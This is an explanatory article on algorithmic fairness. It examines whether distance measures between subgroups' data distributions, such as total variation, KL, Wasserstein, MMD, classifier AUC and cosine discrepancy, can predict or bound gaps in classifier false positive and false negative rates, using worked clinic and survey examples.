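# Can differences between demographic subgroups in a dataset predict unequal classifier error rates?

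## Why a classifier can make more errors for one subgroup

Much research on algorithmic fairness concerns classifiers, which are rules that sort cases into two classes, such as ill or healthy. A classifier can be wrong more often about one demographic subgroup than about another. The usual examples are facial recognition systems and tools that forecast reoffending. Researchers have mostly found such gaps by training a classifier and then counting its errors. A more ambitious approach is to predict from the data alone that a classifier will make more errors for one subgroup, by measuring how far the two subgroups differ (the subgroup discrepancy). How well this can work depends a good deal on which errors one counts.

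### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

An invented clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their next appointment so that it can double-book those slots. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient misses the appointment and 0 if the patient turns up. A 1 is called a "positive". The features, X, are what the clinic knows beforehand. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses only one feature, whether the patient missed an appointment in the past year. The clinic has records for 1,000 older and 500 younger patients. The group attribute, A, is age band, which the classifier does not use.

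A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes. Its score estimates the probability of a positive outcome, which here means missing the next appointment. Of the 440 patients who had missed an appointment before, 300 missed the next one, so these patients get a score of 300/440, or 0.68. Of the 1,060 who had not, 100 missed the next one, so they get a score of 0.09. A threshold turns each score into a decision. At a threshold of 0.5, the clinic flags everyone who has missed an appointment before and nobody else. A confusion table for each subgroup compares the flags with the actual outcomes.

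| Older patients (1,000) | Missed the next appointment | Turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 720 |

| Younger patients (500) | Missed the next appointment | Turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 240 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive. The clinic had flagged 80 of the 800 older patients who turned up, an FPR of 10%, and 60 of the 300 younger patients who turned up, an FPR of 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels negative, which is 30% for the older patients (60 of 200) and 20% for the younger (40 of 200). The base rate, the share of a subgroup whose recorded outcome is positive, is 20% for the older patients and 40% for the younger. Each error rate therefore has a gap of ten percentage points, but the gaps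 run in opposite directions. Younger patients are needlessly double-booked more often, while the clinic overlooks more of the older patients who will not come.

Which subgroup appears worse off depends on the denominator. Older patients have more false positives, 80 against 60. Because the clinic flags 220 people in each subgroup, a flag is also correct less often for older patients (140 times in 220, against 160). But among patients who would have turned up, younger ones are twice as likely to be flagged. Two people could therefore calculate correctly from these tables and still disagree about which subgroup the classifier treats unfairly.

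In both age bands, most patients who had missed an appointment before missed the next one, and most of the others attended. No other rule based on this one feature would make fewer errors for either the older or the younger patients, so the unequal error rates don't come from a fault in training. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even models that predict as well as possible for every subgroup, from large and representative data, will usually perform unequally across subgroups whose data differ.

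The gap in error rates also depends on the chosen threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that a threshold of 0.5 on the true probability minimises the total number of mistakes, which is the right aim only if both kinds are equally harmful. Suppose a needless double-booking does three times the harm of an empty slot. For a patient with probability p of missing the appointment, the expected harm is 3(1 − p) if the clinic flags them and p if it doesn't, so flagging does less harm only when p is above 0.75. No patient scores that high, so the clinic should flag nobody. The FPR then falls to zero and the FNR rises to 100% in both age bands, which removes the error gaps but makes the classifier useless. With more features, the scores would spread out and changing the threshold would trade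 one kind of error for the other more gradually. But anyone who uses a discrepancy in the data to predict the gap may be doing so before the threshold has been chosen.

### Taking a subgroup's data apart

Everything the clinic's records hold about one subgroup, apart from its size, is a joint distribution of features and outcomes, P(X,Y|A). One can split it in two ways:

P(X,Y|A) = P(X|A) · P(Y|X,A)

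P(X,Y|A) = P(Y|A) · P(X|Y,A)

The first line starts from the features. P(X|A) is how common each kind of patient is in the subgroup, and P(Y|X,A), the outcome relationship, is the chance that each kind misses an appointment. The second line starts from the outcome. P(Y|A) gives the base rate, and P(X|Y,A) describes the patients who miss appointments and, separately, those who turn up.

All of these quantities can be read from the tables. In the first split, 22% of older patients and 44% of younger patients have missed an appointment before. Among patients with that history, the chance of missing the next appointment is 64% for the older and 73% for the younger. Among those without it, the chance is 8% and 14%. In the second split, the base rates are 20% for older patients and 40% for younger patients. Among older patients, 70% of those who miss the next appointment and 10% of those who turn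 up have missed one before. For younger patients, these figures are 80% and 20%. The 10% and 20% are also the false positive rates, because if a classifier uses only X, the distribution of X among a subgroup's actual negatives determines its FPR once the threshold is set.

Both splits are true of any dataset, but which part could stay the same across subgroups depends on what causes what. When the features cause the outcome, Pfohl and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which only P(X|A) differs between subgroups, from outcome shift, in which P(Y|X,A) differs. When the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes what a doctor sees on a scan, they call the difference label shift if only the base rate differs and presentation shift if P(X|Y,A) differs. Jones and Glocker (2025) give an ultrasound example of differences in presentation in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset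 Biases*. Hospitals in different places refer patients at different stages of the same disease, so the same diagnosis comes with different images.

To see how this affects prediction, we can leave the older patients unchanged, hold the share of younger patients who have missed an appointment before at 44%, and vary only what underlies that share.

| What the younger patients share with the older | Base rate, younger | FPR, younger | FPR gap |
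|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the tables above) | 40% | 20% | 10 points |
| The outcome relationship (covariate shift) | 32% | 24% | 14 points |
| The features within each outcome (label shift) | 57% | 10% | none |

All three rows have the same best rule at a threshold of 0.5 and the same difference in features, 44% against 22%. Any discrepancy computed from P(X|A) alone is therefore also the same in all three. But the gap in FPR differs between the rows, at ten points, fourteen points and zero.

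### Where else subgroups can differ

The two splits name features, base rate and outcome relationship, but not subgroup size. The clinic has twice as many older patients as younger ones, so a classifier trained on everyone will fit the older patients' patterns more closely, and its estimates for younger patients will rest on fewer cases. Predictability is easy to overlook because it is part of the outcome relationship. If younger patients miss appointments mostly because their work shifts change, and the records contain nothing about shifts, then many of them will have a predicted probability near 50%, and even the best rule will often be wrong about them.

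*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a subgroup's expected error rate into noise (mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make with these features), variance (mistakes that depend on the particular sample of training cases) and bias (mistakes made because the chosen type of model is too rigid to fit the subgroup's pattern). More cases reduce the variance, but reducing the noise requires new features. The bias depends on the choice of model, which someone who has only the dataset may not know.

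Error rates also depend on label quality, because the recorded outcome may not be the true one. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports and is less accurate for reports in some languages. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, cite arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol, and illnesses that doctors miss in patients with poor access to care. When such mistakes run systematically against one subgroup, the data have label bias, which distorts the counts in the confusion table. If the clinic's receptionists record older patients' missed appointments as attended, a correct flag on such a patient counts as a false positive, and the measured error gap no longer matches the true one. Ceccon and colleagues say it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether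 a difference between groups is real or comes from biased records.

### What "before training" means

*Pre-training Bias Metrics*, from the AWS manual, lists metrics that users can compute on a raw dataset without any model's output. One compares the sizes of the subgroups, and the rest compare their recorded outcomes. None compares their features, so "pre-training metric" is a broader term than "subgroup discrepancy".

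Comparing features is harder when there are hundreds of them, because the subgroups may differ in combinations of features. *Classification* uses web browsing as its example. A visit to one particular site is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a long browsing history combines many such visits and is strong evidence. A common solution is to train a small model to predict the subgroup from the features. If it succeeds, the subgroups' features differ. The usual measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that a random member of one subgroup gets a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. One of the measures that Ceccon and colleagues propose needs a base classifier that predicts the outcome itself, which is close to training the final classifier. "Before training" thus means before the final classifier is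 trained, and other models may already have been trained by then.

Measures taken on a dataset do not capture the effects of later steps, such as training. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a paper on datasets of facial expressions, warns that dataset metrics and model metrics cannot replace each other, because a model trained on a dataset with a good score can still make unequal errors. Developers can also get an acceptable model from a dataset with a bad score if they correct for the problem during training.

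There are still good reasons to measure bias in a dataset before training a model. A statistics office or hospital that releases a dataset may never see the models other people build on it, so it can check only the data. Training costs money, and AWS recommends using its metrics to find bias before spending it. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 10* text of July 2026, also makes bias part of the data governance it requires for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. A developer who finds unequal error rates only after training has few good options. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of how training shapes models, argues that fairness work remains trial and error because no theory links a dataset's properties to the model's behaviour.

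### Four meanings of "predict"

The claim that a difference between subgroups predicts unequal error rates can mean four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The weakest claim is that a large discrepancy warns of possible unequal error rates. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) claim roughly this in *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis*, where they expect their measure to "alert AI users to the risk of fairness issues". Supporting even this claim requires comparing cases with large and small discrepancies and finding that error gaps are more common when the discrepancy is large. Subgroups almost always differ somewhat, so a warning triggered by any difference would apply to nearly every dataset and be useless.

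A stronger claim is that pairs of subgroups, or whole datasets, with larger discrepancies will have larger gaps in error rates. Ceccon and colleagues offer their measures for roughly this purpose, comparing datasets with one another, and say that they have no cut-off between mild and excessive bias. Ranking by features alone can fail, as in the clinic example, where the same discrepancy occurred with three different gaps.

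Estimating the size of the gap requires still more evidence. A researcher might claim, for example, that a discrepancy of a given size goes with an FPR gap of eight points, plus or minus two. To support this claim, the researcher has to fit the relation on some datasets, test it on others, and state the threshold. A distance between two distributions also has no sign, so predicting which subgroup will have the higher FPR requires other information.

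The last of the four is a bound, a proof that the error gap cannot exceed some figure for any classifier of a stated kind. It is the strongest because it allows no exceptions, but it does not imply the others. A dataset with a bound of 40 percentage points may have a gap of 2, while another with a bound of 20 may have a gap of 15. A bound can also be too loose to be useful, such as a bound of 100 points, which no error gap can exceed.

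## Measuring how far two subgroups differ

Predicting error gaps from data requires a numerical measure of how far two subgroups differ. In *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023) compared 118 methods for measuring how far datasets differ in general. Fairness research regularly uses only a handful of these, and they can rank the same pairs of subgroups differently.

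An invented survey will serve as the example for all the measures. It sorts people into three profiles by how hard they find it to pay for heating: no trouble, some trouble and severe trouble. In the north, the shares in these profiles are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for older people and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for younger people. In the south, where few people have trouble, the shares are (0.98, 0.02, 0) for older people and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) for younger people. In the formulas, uᵢ is the share of older people in profile i, and vᵢ is the share of younger people.

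### Comparing shares profile by profile

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

In the north this is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30, and in the south it is 0.08. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no profile in common. It also equals the largest difference in probability for any single event, which in the north is the 30-point difference in severe trouble. Gibbs and Su point out in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (2002) that some authors leave out the ½, so published values may be twice as large. Total variation ignores how similar the profiles are. If the younger northerners had shares of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so that the extra hardship was only "some trouble", the distance would still be 0.30.

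Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the ratios of the shares:

KL(u‖v) = Σ uᵢ ln(uᵢ/vᵢ)

In the north, this is 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.275 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence ranges from zero to infinity and usually depends on which subgroup comes first. The north has the same value in both directions only because its two sets of shares are mirror images. In the south, KL(u‖v) is 0.083 but KL(v‖u) is infinite, because 8% of younger people have a profile that no older person has. Analysts often avoid this by replacing the zero with a small share. If we assume that one older person in a thousand has severe trouble, KL(v‖u) falls to 0.27, about the same as in the north. If we assume one in ten thousand, it is 0.46. We could not tell from a survey of a few hundred people which assumption is closer to the truth.

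Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each subgroup with the average of the two, m = (u + v)/2:

JS = ½ KL(u‖m) + ½ KL(v‖m)

Every profile that occurs in either subgroup also occurs in m, so no ratio is infinite. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) gives the upper limit of the Jensen–Shannon divergence as ln 2, or 0.693, and notes that its square root is a true distance. This means, among other things, that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The divergence is 0.066 in the north and 0.029 in the south. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the profiles, but its units are harder to interpret.

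### Using order and scale

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares cumulative shares. If F(x) and G(x) are the shares of the two subgroups at or below a value x, then

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

In the north, 50% of older people and 20% of younger people have no trouble, and 80% and 50% have at most some trouble. The largest difference is therefore 0.30, and in the south it is 0.08. The range is again 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su note that stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the result as long as the order stays the same, so income and its logarithm give the same number. But the method works only on ordered values, which limits it to one feature at a time.

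Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the values are. It is the smallest average distance that members of one subgroup would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. For a single feature,

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

If neighbouring profiles are one step apart, this measure is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 steps in the north, because 30% of people would have to move two steps, and 0.16 steps in the south. For the milder distribution (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), it would be 0.3. Its upper limit is the largest distance between any two values, which is two steps here.

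These three measures can give very different results for the same two subgroups. If one subgroup is spread evenly over the even ages from 20 to 80, and the other over the odd ages from 21 to 81, total variation is at its maximum of 1 because no age occurs in both. Yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.03, and the Wasserstein distance is one year. For most purposes these subgroups are nearly the same age, so total variation is misleading here.

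Computing Wasserstein distance over several features requires deciding how to weigh them against each other, such as how many pounds of income count as much as a year of age. If the analyst records income in pounds, it will far outweigh age, but in millions of pounds it will hardly count. Analysts often standardise every feature to the same spread, but this is also a choice about how to weigh them.

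Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with similarity. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x,y) that says how alike two people are. In the formula, x and x′ are two random older people, y and y′ are two random younger people, and E stands for an average:

MMD² = E k(x,x′) + E k(y,y′) − 2 E k(x,y)

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest difference between the two subgroups' average values of any function in a family determined by the kernel. MMD is large when people resemble members of their own subgroup more than members of the other.

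The kernel affects both the size of MMD and which differences it can detect. If k is 1 for two people with the same profile and 0 otherwise, MMD in the north is 0.42. If k multiplies their profile numbers (1, 2 or 3), MMD is the difference between the average profile numbers, 0.6. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that values from different kernels are not comparable. With the multiplying kernel, MMD is zero whenever the averages are equal, even if the subgroups differ in other ways. In an example from Gretton and colleagues, a more flexible polynomial kernel fails to distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance but different shapes. With a Gaussian kernel, under which similarity decreases smoothly with distance, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

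### Training a model to tell the subgroups apart

An analyst who trains a helper model to predict the subgroup doesn't have to decide how much a difference in one feature counts relative to a difference in another. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The analyst pools the two subgroups, labels each person by subgroup, trains the model on part of the data and uses it to score the remaining people.

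Lopez-Paz and Oquab report accuracy, which works well when the subgroups are of equal size. If 90% of the people are in one subgroup, a model that always names that subgroup will be 90% accurate without having learned anything. AUC avoids this problem. If s is the model's score for being younger,

AUC = P(s(y) > s(x)) + ½ P(s(y) = s(x))

where x is a random older person and y a random younger one. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, explain that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, vᵢ/uᵢ. In the north the ratios for the three profiles are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. A random younger person has a higher score than a random older one 55% of the time, and they tie 29% of the time, so the AUC is 0.55 + 0.145 = 0.695. In the south it is 0.541.

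With the best possible model, this approach is closely related to total variation (TV). *Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the well-known result that the lowest achievable error for subgroups of equal size is ½ − ½TV, which is 35% in the north. The best AUC is always between ½ + ½TV and ½ + TV. Chen and Lei quote this result using the doubled version of total variation.

A real helper model may separate the subgroups much less well than the best possible model. Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no features. The two answers always match in one subgroup and never match in the other. In both subgroups, half the people answer yes to each. A logistic regression on the two features can do no better than an AUC of 0.5, while a small decision tree can reach 1. Comparing the features one at a time would also show no difference. An AUC near 0.5 therefore means only that this model could not separate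 the subgroups. Ceccon and colleagues call their helper's AUC "sAUC" and use it to measure how strongly a dataset's features act as proxies for the protected attribute.

A high AUC can also be uninformative. One feature that identifies the subgroup, such as a title of Mr or Mrs, is enough to bring the AUC close to 1, even if that feature has nothing to do with the outcome. Other differences between the subgroups can then hardly raise it.

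### Latent classes and the cosine discrepancy

Yuan and colleagues compared ethnic groups on survey questions about health, housing and energy taken together. Their method reduces each person's answers to a single class, then compares how the subgroups are spread over the classes.

The first step is latent class analysis. It assumes that each person belongs to one of a few classes that nobody observes directly, and that people in different classes tend to give different answers. The probability that a person is in class c and gives the answers q is

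p(c, q) = p(c) · p(q|c)

where p(c) is the size of the class and p(q|c) is the chance of those answers within it. In the standard version, answers are independent of each other within a class, so p(q|c) is a product with one term per question. Software searches for the class sizes and answer probabilities that best fit everyone's answers, without using the subgroups.

Suppose the method finds two classes. The larger contains 60% of people, of whom 10% have trouble paying for heating and 20% are in poor health. In the smaller, these figures are 70% and 60%. A person in poor health who has no trouble paying for heating could belong to either class. The probability of being in the larger class and fitting this description is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.108, compared with 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072 for the smaller, so the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the larger. The method assigns each person to one class,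 so it counts this person fully towards the larger and discards the 40% chance that they belong to the smaller.

The analyst then works out what share of each subgroup is in each class and treats these shares as a vector. The cosine discrepancy is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such vectors:

Δ = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If we treat the three heating profiles as classes, the north has u · v = 0.29 and |u| |v| = 0.38, so its discrepancy is 1 − 0.29/0.38 = 0.237. The discrepancy is 0 for identical shares and 1 for subgroups with no class in common. Yuan and colleagues chose it over KL, Wasserstein and other distances because of this fixed range, though total variation on the same shares also ranges from 0 to 1.

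The south's cosine discrepancy is only 0.004, even though severe trouble affects 8% of younger people and none of the older ones. The calculation multiplies and squares the shares, so a class that holds at least nine-tenths of both subgroups outweighs the others, and the two vectors point in almost the same direction. If a classifier's positive predictions were mostly about people with severe trouble, this small discrepancy would be a poor warning of unequal error rates.

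The method also discards differences within a class. Two subgroups with the same class shares have a discrepancy of zero even if their members answered some questions quite differently.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

| Measure | Range | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| KL, older to younger | 0 to infinity | 0.275 | 0.083 |
| KL, younger to older | 0 to infinity | 0.275 | infinite |
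| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MMD, same-profile kernel | 0 to 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Cosine discrepancy | 0 to 1 | 0.237 | 0.004 |
| AUC of the best helper model | 0.5 to 1 | 0.695 | 0.541 |

By most measures, the age groups differ more in the north than in the south, but the KL divergence from younger to older is larger in the south. Among the measures that are larger in the north, the ratio between the regions also varies. Total variation is about four times as large in the north as in the south, while cosine discrepancy is about sixty times as large.

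Gibbs and Su give an example in which the disagreement between measures does not depend on an infinite value. The reference distribution is spread evenly over ten values. A second is spread evenly over five of them, and a third has 60% on one value and 10% on each of four others. The second and third both have a total variation of 0.5 from the reference, but their KL divergences from it are 0.693 and 1.075, and their cosine discrepancies are 0.29 and 0.50.

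A link between "discrepancy" and error gaps is specific to the measure of discrepancy used, because another measure might have ranked the same subgroups differently. An analyst who tries several measures and reports only the one that best matches the error gaps will make the link look stronger than it is.

### Estimating a distance from a sample

The calculations so far are based on exact shares. In practice, shares are estimated from samples, which makes most of these distances too large on average. Two samples differ by chance even if the subgroups do not, and because a distance cannot be negative, these chance differences do not cancel out. Suppose two subgroups are identical, each spread evenly over 100 profiles. The true total variation is zero, but its expected value is about 0.52 with 100 people sampled from each subgroup and about 0.06 with 10,000 from each.

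The bias in the measured distance is larger for smaller subgroups. With 10,000 people from one of those identical subgroups and 100 from the other, the expected distance is about 0.38. Minorities can therefore appear further from the majority than they are, and ranking subgroups by discrepancy may partly rank them by size. In one survey that Yuan and colleagues used, the cosine discrepancy between African and Caribbean respondents was 0.001 in England but 0.54 in Scotland. They suggest that the Caribbean group's background explains the Scottish figure, but the Scottish sample had at most 253 people across six ethnic groups, so chance could explain much of it. Drawing the same number of people from every subgroup makes such comparisons fairer but discards data.

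Extra features make the problem worse. Seven yes-or-no features produce 128 possible profiles, and twenty produce more than a million. With that many profiles, hardly any two people in a sample share one, and the estimated total variation is close to 1 whatever its true value. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) report that the sample size needed for most common distances can grow exponentially with the number of features. They also tested this on US census data, comparing, for example, people who earn more than $50,000 with people who earn less, or the residents of two states. Their samples ranged from 1,000 people to the full datasets of roughly 10,000 to 380,000. The estimates of total variation and Wasserstein distance kept changing as the samples grew, so even the largest sample may not have given the true value. The MMD estimates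 stabilized at much smaller sample sizes.

But the MMD in this experiment used a kernel that measures the share of features on which two people match. With that kernel, MMD² is an average, over the features, of the squared difference between the subgroups' distributions of each feature. It ignores combinations of features, which take so much data to estimate. It would therefore be zero for the two subgroups where one's answers always match and the other's never do.

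Němeček and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps some combinations of features. Their distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the share of people who fit one simple description, such as "female and over 65". The required sample size grows only in proportion to the number of features, but the guarantee is still loose at ordinary sample sizes. For ten yes-or-no features and 10,000 people from each population, by their theorem, the true distance is at most 0.14 above the estimate with at least 90% probability.

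The plain estimate of MMD compares each person with themselves, which pushes it upwards. Gretton and colleagues give a version of MMD² that leaves out these comparisons and is right on average, although it can be negative when the subgroups are similar. A helper model avoids most of the upward bias if it is scored only on people it was not trained on, but its estimates are still noisy. For two identical subgroups of equal size and 100 people held out, its accuracy will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95 cases out of 100. Holding out more people reduces this noise but leaves fewer for training, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) concludes that such tests do not suit small datasets. Chen and Lei reduce the loss of training data by rotating the held-out part, so that each person is used for both training and testing, but never in the same round.

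In latent class analysis, the analyst must also choose the number of classes. Yuan and colleagues tried 2 to 10 classes on their smallest survey and 2 to 30 on the others, checked the fit on held-out data and looked for the "elbow", the point after which more classes improve the fit only slightly. They acknowledge that other settings may give slightly different results, but the heating example shows that the effect can be large. Merging "some trouble" and "severe trouble" in the north reduces the cosine discrepancy from 0.237 to 0.143. Merging "no trouble" and "severe trouble", though a strange choice, would reduce it to zero.

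A permutation test checks whether chance alone could explain an estimate. The analyst shuffles the subgroup labels, recomputes the distance and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* explains, if the subgroups have the same distribution, shuffling the labels doesn't change the distribution of the estimate, so the real estimate should look like one of the shuffled ones. With 100 people from each subgroup and 100 equally common profiles, an estimated total variation of 0.55 would be unremarkable, because shuffling typically gives about 0.52. The test works for any of these measures, but it only checks whether there is a difference, not whether the difference is large enough to matter. In a census with tens of thousands of people in each subgroup, it can easily detect a difference far too small to affect a classifier.

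### Features, labels or one outcome at a time

Each of these formulas compares two distributions, which the analyst has to choose. Most of the methods that Stolte and colleagues reviewed use only the features and have no meaningful way to include an outcome. Measures in fairness software often compare outcomes instead. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a tool that checks a dataset before training, mainly by comparing how often each subgroup has a positive label.

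Oldfield and colleagues' results show that a measure based on labels may reveal little about how subgroups' features differ. One of the methods they tested, the Disparate Impact Remover, edits the features so that the subgroups look more alike. On a census dataset about income, the ratio between the subgroups' rates of positive labels was 0.36 both before and after the editing. The method doesn't change the labels, so this ratio could not have changed, but Oldfield and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method does little on its own.

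A third option is to compare features only among people with the same outcome, which gives a class-conditional discrepancy. In the appointment clinic from the previous section, the total variation between the two age groups is 0.22 for the features (44% minus 22%) and 0.20 for the labels (40% minus 20%). For the features of patients who turned up, it is 0.10 (20% minus 10%). In the label-shift version of the clinic, the younger patients' base rate is 57% instead of 40%, and the features within each outcome have the same distribution in both age groups. The distance between the groups' features is still 0.22 across all patients, but it is zero among those who turned up. The distances of 0.10 and zero equal the FPR gaps in the two versions because the clinic's rule uses a single yes-or-no feature.

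The analyst can make any of the measures class-conditional. For example, to get a helper model's AUC among true negatives, the analyst trains and tests the model on true negatives only. This requires recorded outcomes and leaves fewer people to compare (300 of the clinic's 500 younger patients), which increases the upward bias. Label bias also puts some people in the wrong outcome class.

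## What a discrepancy guarantees about error rates

In the appointment clinic, the class-conditional total variation distance matched the FPR gap because there was only one yes-or-no feature. With more features, the total variation distance between the two subgroups' actual negatives is an upper bound on the FPR gap of any classifier that sees only the features.

### Why the ceiling holds

A classifier of this kind treats people with the same features alike, so it divides all possible feature values into those it flags and those it doesn't. Let R be the set of values it flags, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of features among the true negatives of the two subgroups. A subgroup's FPR is the share of its true negatives whose features are in R. Therefore

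FPR gap = |P₀(R) − P₁(R)| ≤ max |P₀(E) − P₁(E)| = TV(P₀, P₁)

where the maximum is over every set E of feature values. R is one of those sets, so its difference cannot exceed the maximum, which is total variation by definition. The same argument for true positives gives a ceiling on the FNR gap. For all members of the subgroups, it gives a ceiling on the gap in selection rates, the shares of each subgroup that the classifier flags.

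The proof assumes nothing about the training method, the threshold or the quality of the classifier. It extends to classifiers that decide partly at random. A lemma in *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) shows that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average scores of two groups differ by at most the total variation distance between the groups.

The ceiling applies to every classifier, including the worst one, so it is a poor predictor of the gap for any particular one. Suppose the northern heating profiles described true negatives, with shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for older people and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for younger people. The ceiling is then 30 points. A classifier that flags only severe trouble reaches it, with FPRs of 20% for older people and 50% for younger people. A classifier that flags only "some trouble" has an FPR of 30% in both subgroups, so it has no gap.

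Most other measures don't put a ceiling on the FPR gap, because the gap is a difference in the probability of one event and they measure something else. In the south, for example, the cosine discrepancy was tiny even though the subgroups differed by eight points in severe trouble. The Wasserstein distance between the even ages and the odd ages was only one year, yet a rule that flagged even ages would flag everyone in one subgroup and nobody in the other. KL divergence can be converted to a ceiling on total variation using Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that says total variation is at most √(KL/2). In the north, that ceiling is 0.37 and the true total variation is 0.30.

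*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) derives the same ceiling using a helper model that predicts the subgroup. If a classifier flags a much larger share of actual negatives in one subgroup than in the other, its flags can be used to predict the subgroup. The best possible helper must be at least as accurate as that prediction. With equal numbers of actual negatives from each subgroup, a best possible accuracy of 65% therefore means that no classifier has an FPR gap above 30 points (twice the accuracy, minus one). A real helper may be less accurate than the best possible one, which would make the calculated ceiling too low.

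### What the ceiling requires

The calculation needs records of the outcome that the classifier will predict. A statistics office that releases only features cannot tell its users which people will have a negative outcome. If the records contain label bias, the ceiling applies to the FPR gap measured against those records, and the true gap may be larger.

The classifier must also not take subgroup membership as an input. If it does, it can flag different feature values in each subgroup. A rule that flagged every younger patient and no older one would have an FPR gap of 100 points even if the other features had identical distributions in both subgroups. Counting membership as a feature would always make the distance 1 and the ceiling 100 points. Including a close proxy, such as the title Mr or Mrs for sex, has nearly the same effect.

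The bound holds again if we add a term for how differently the classifier treats two people who differ only in membership. *FairSHAP* (2025) does this for average scores, using the average change in score when membership flips. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) does it for the FPR when each subgroup has its own threshold, using a term that grows with the distance between the thresholds. Both terms depend on the finished classifier, so the data alone isn't enough to calculate them. A classifier can also use membership without creating a gap. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives conditions on the data under which the best such classifiers have equal error rates at every threshold.

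### Three small datasets

Without outcome data, an analyst can only compare the features of everyone in each subgroup. The following three datasets show how misleading this comparison can be about error rates. Each has one yes-or-no feature, X, and the classifier flags people whose probability of a positive outcome, estimated from the pooled data, is above 0.5.

Subgroups can differ greatly in a feature that the classifier ignores. In one example, X is 1 for 90% of one subgroup and 10% of the other, so the discrepancy is 0.80. Everyone has a 30% chance of a positive outcome, whatever their X, so X doesn't help predict the outcome. The classifier flags nobody, and both FPRs are zero. A less artificial example would add a second feature that is unrelated to X and predicts the outcome in the same way in both subgroups. The classifier would then flag some people, but the FPRs would still be equal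 and the discrepancy would still be 0.80.

**Reversed outcomes.** X is 1 for half of each subgroup, so the discrepancy is zero. In the larger subgroup, with 80% of the people, the probability of a positive outcome is 0.9 if X is 1 and 0.1 if X is 0. These probabilities are swapped in the smaller subgroup. For the pooled data, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 when X is 1 and 0.26 when X is 0, so the classifier flags everyone with X = 1. It therefore flags 10% of the people with negative outcomes in the larger subgroup and 90% of those in the smaller one, and these percentages are the subgroups' FPRs.

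In this example, the subgroups have base rates of 20% and 80%, but within each outcome the features have the same distribution in both. X is 1 for 90% of people whose outcome is positive and 10% of people whose outcome is negative. X is therefore 1 for 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of one subgroup and 74% of the other, a discrepancy of 0.48. If the subgroups are equally large, the classifier flags everyone with X = 1, and the FPR is 10% in both.

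| Dataset | Discrepancy, everyone | Discrepancy, true negatives | FPRs | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored feature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% and 0% | none |
| Reversed outcomes | 0 | 0.80 | 10% and 90% | 80 points |
| Different base rates | 0.48 | 0 | 10% and 10% | none |

Only one dataset has a gap in false positive rate (FPR), and in that dataset the subgroups' features don't differ. The class-conditional discrepancy is never smaller than the FPR gap, consistent with the proof, but it wrongly indicates a gap when the subgroups differ in a feature the classifier ignores.

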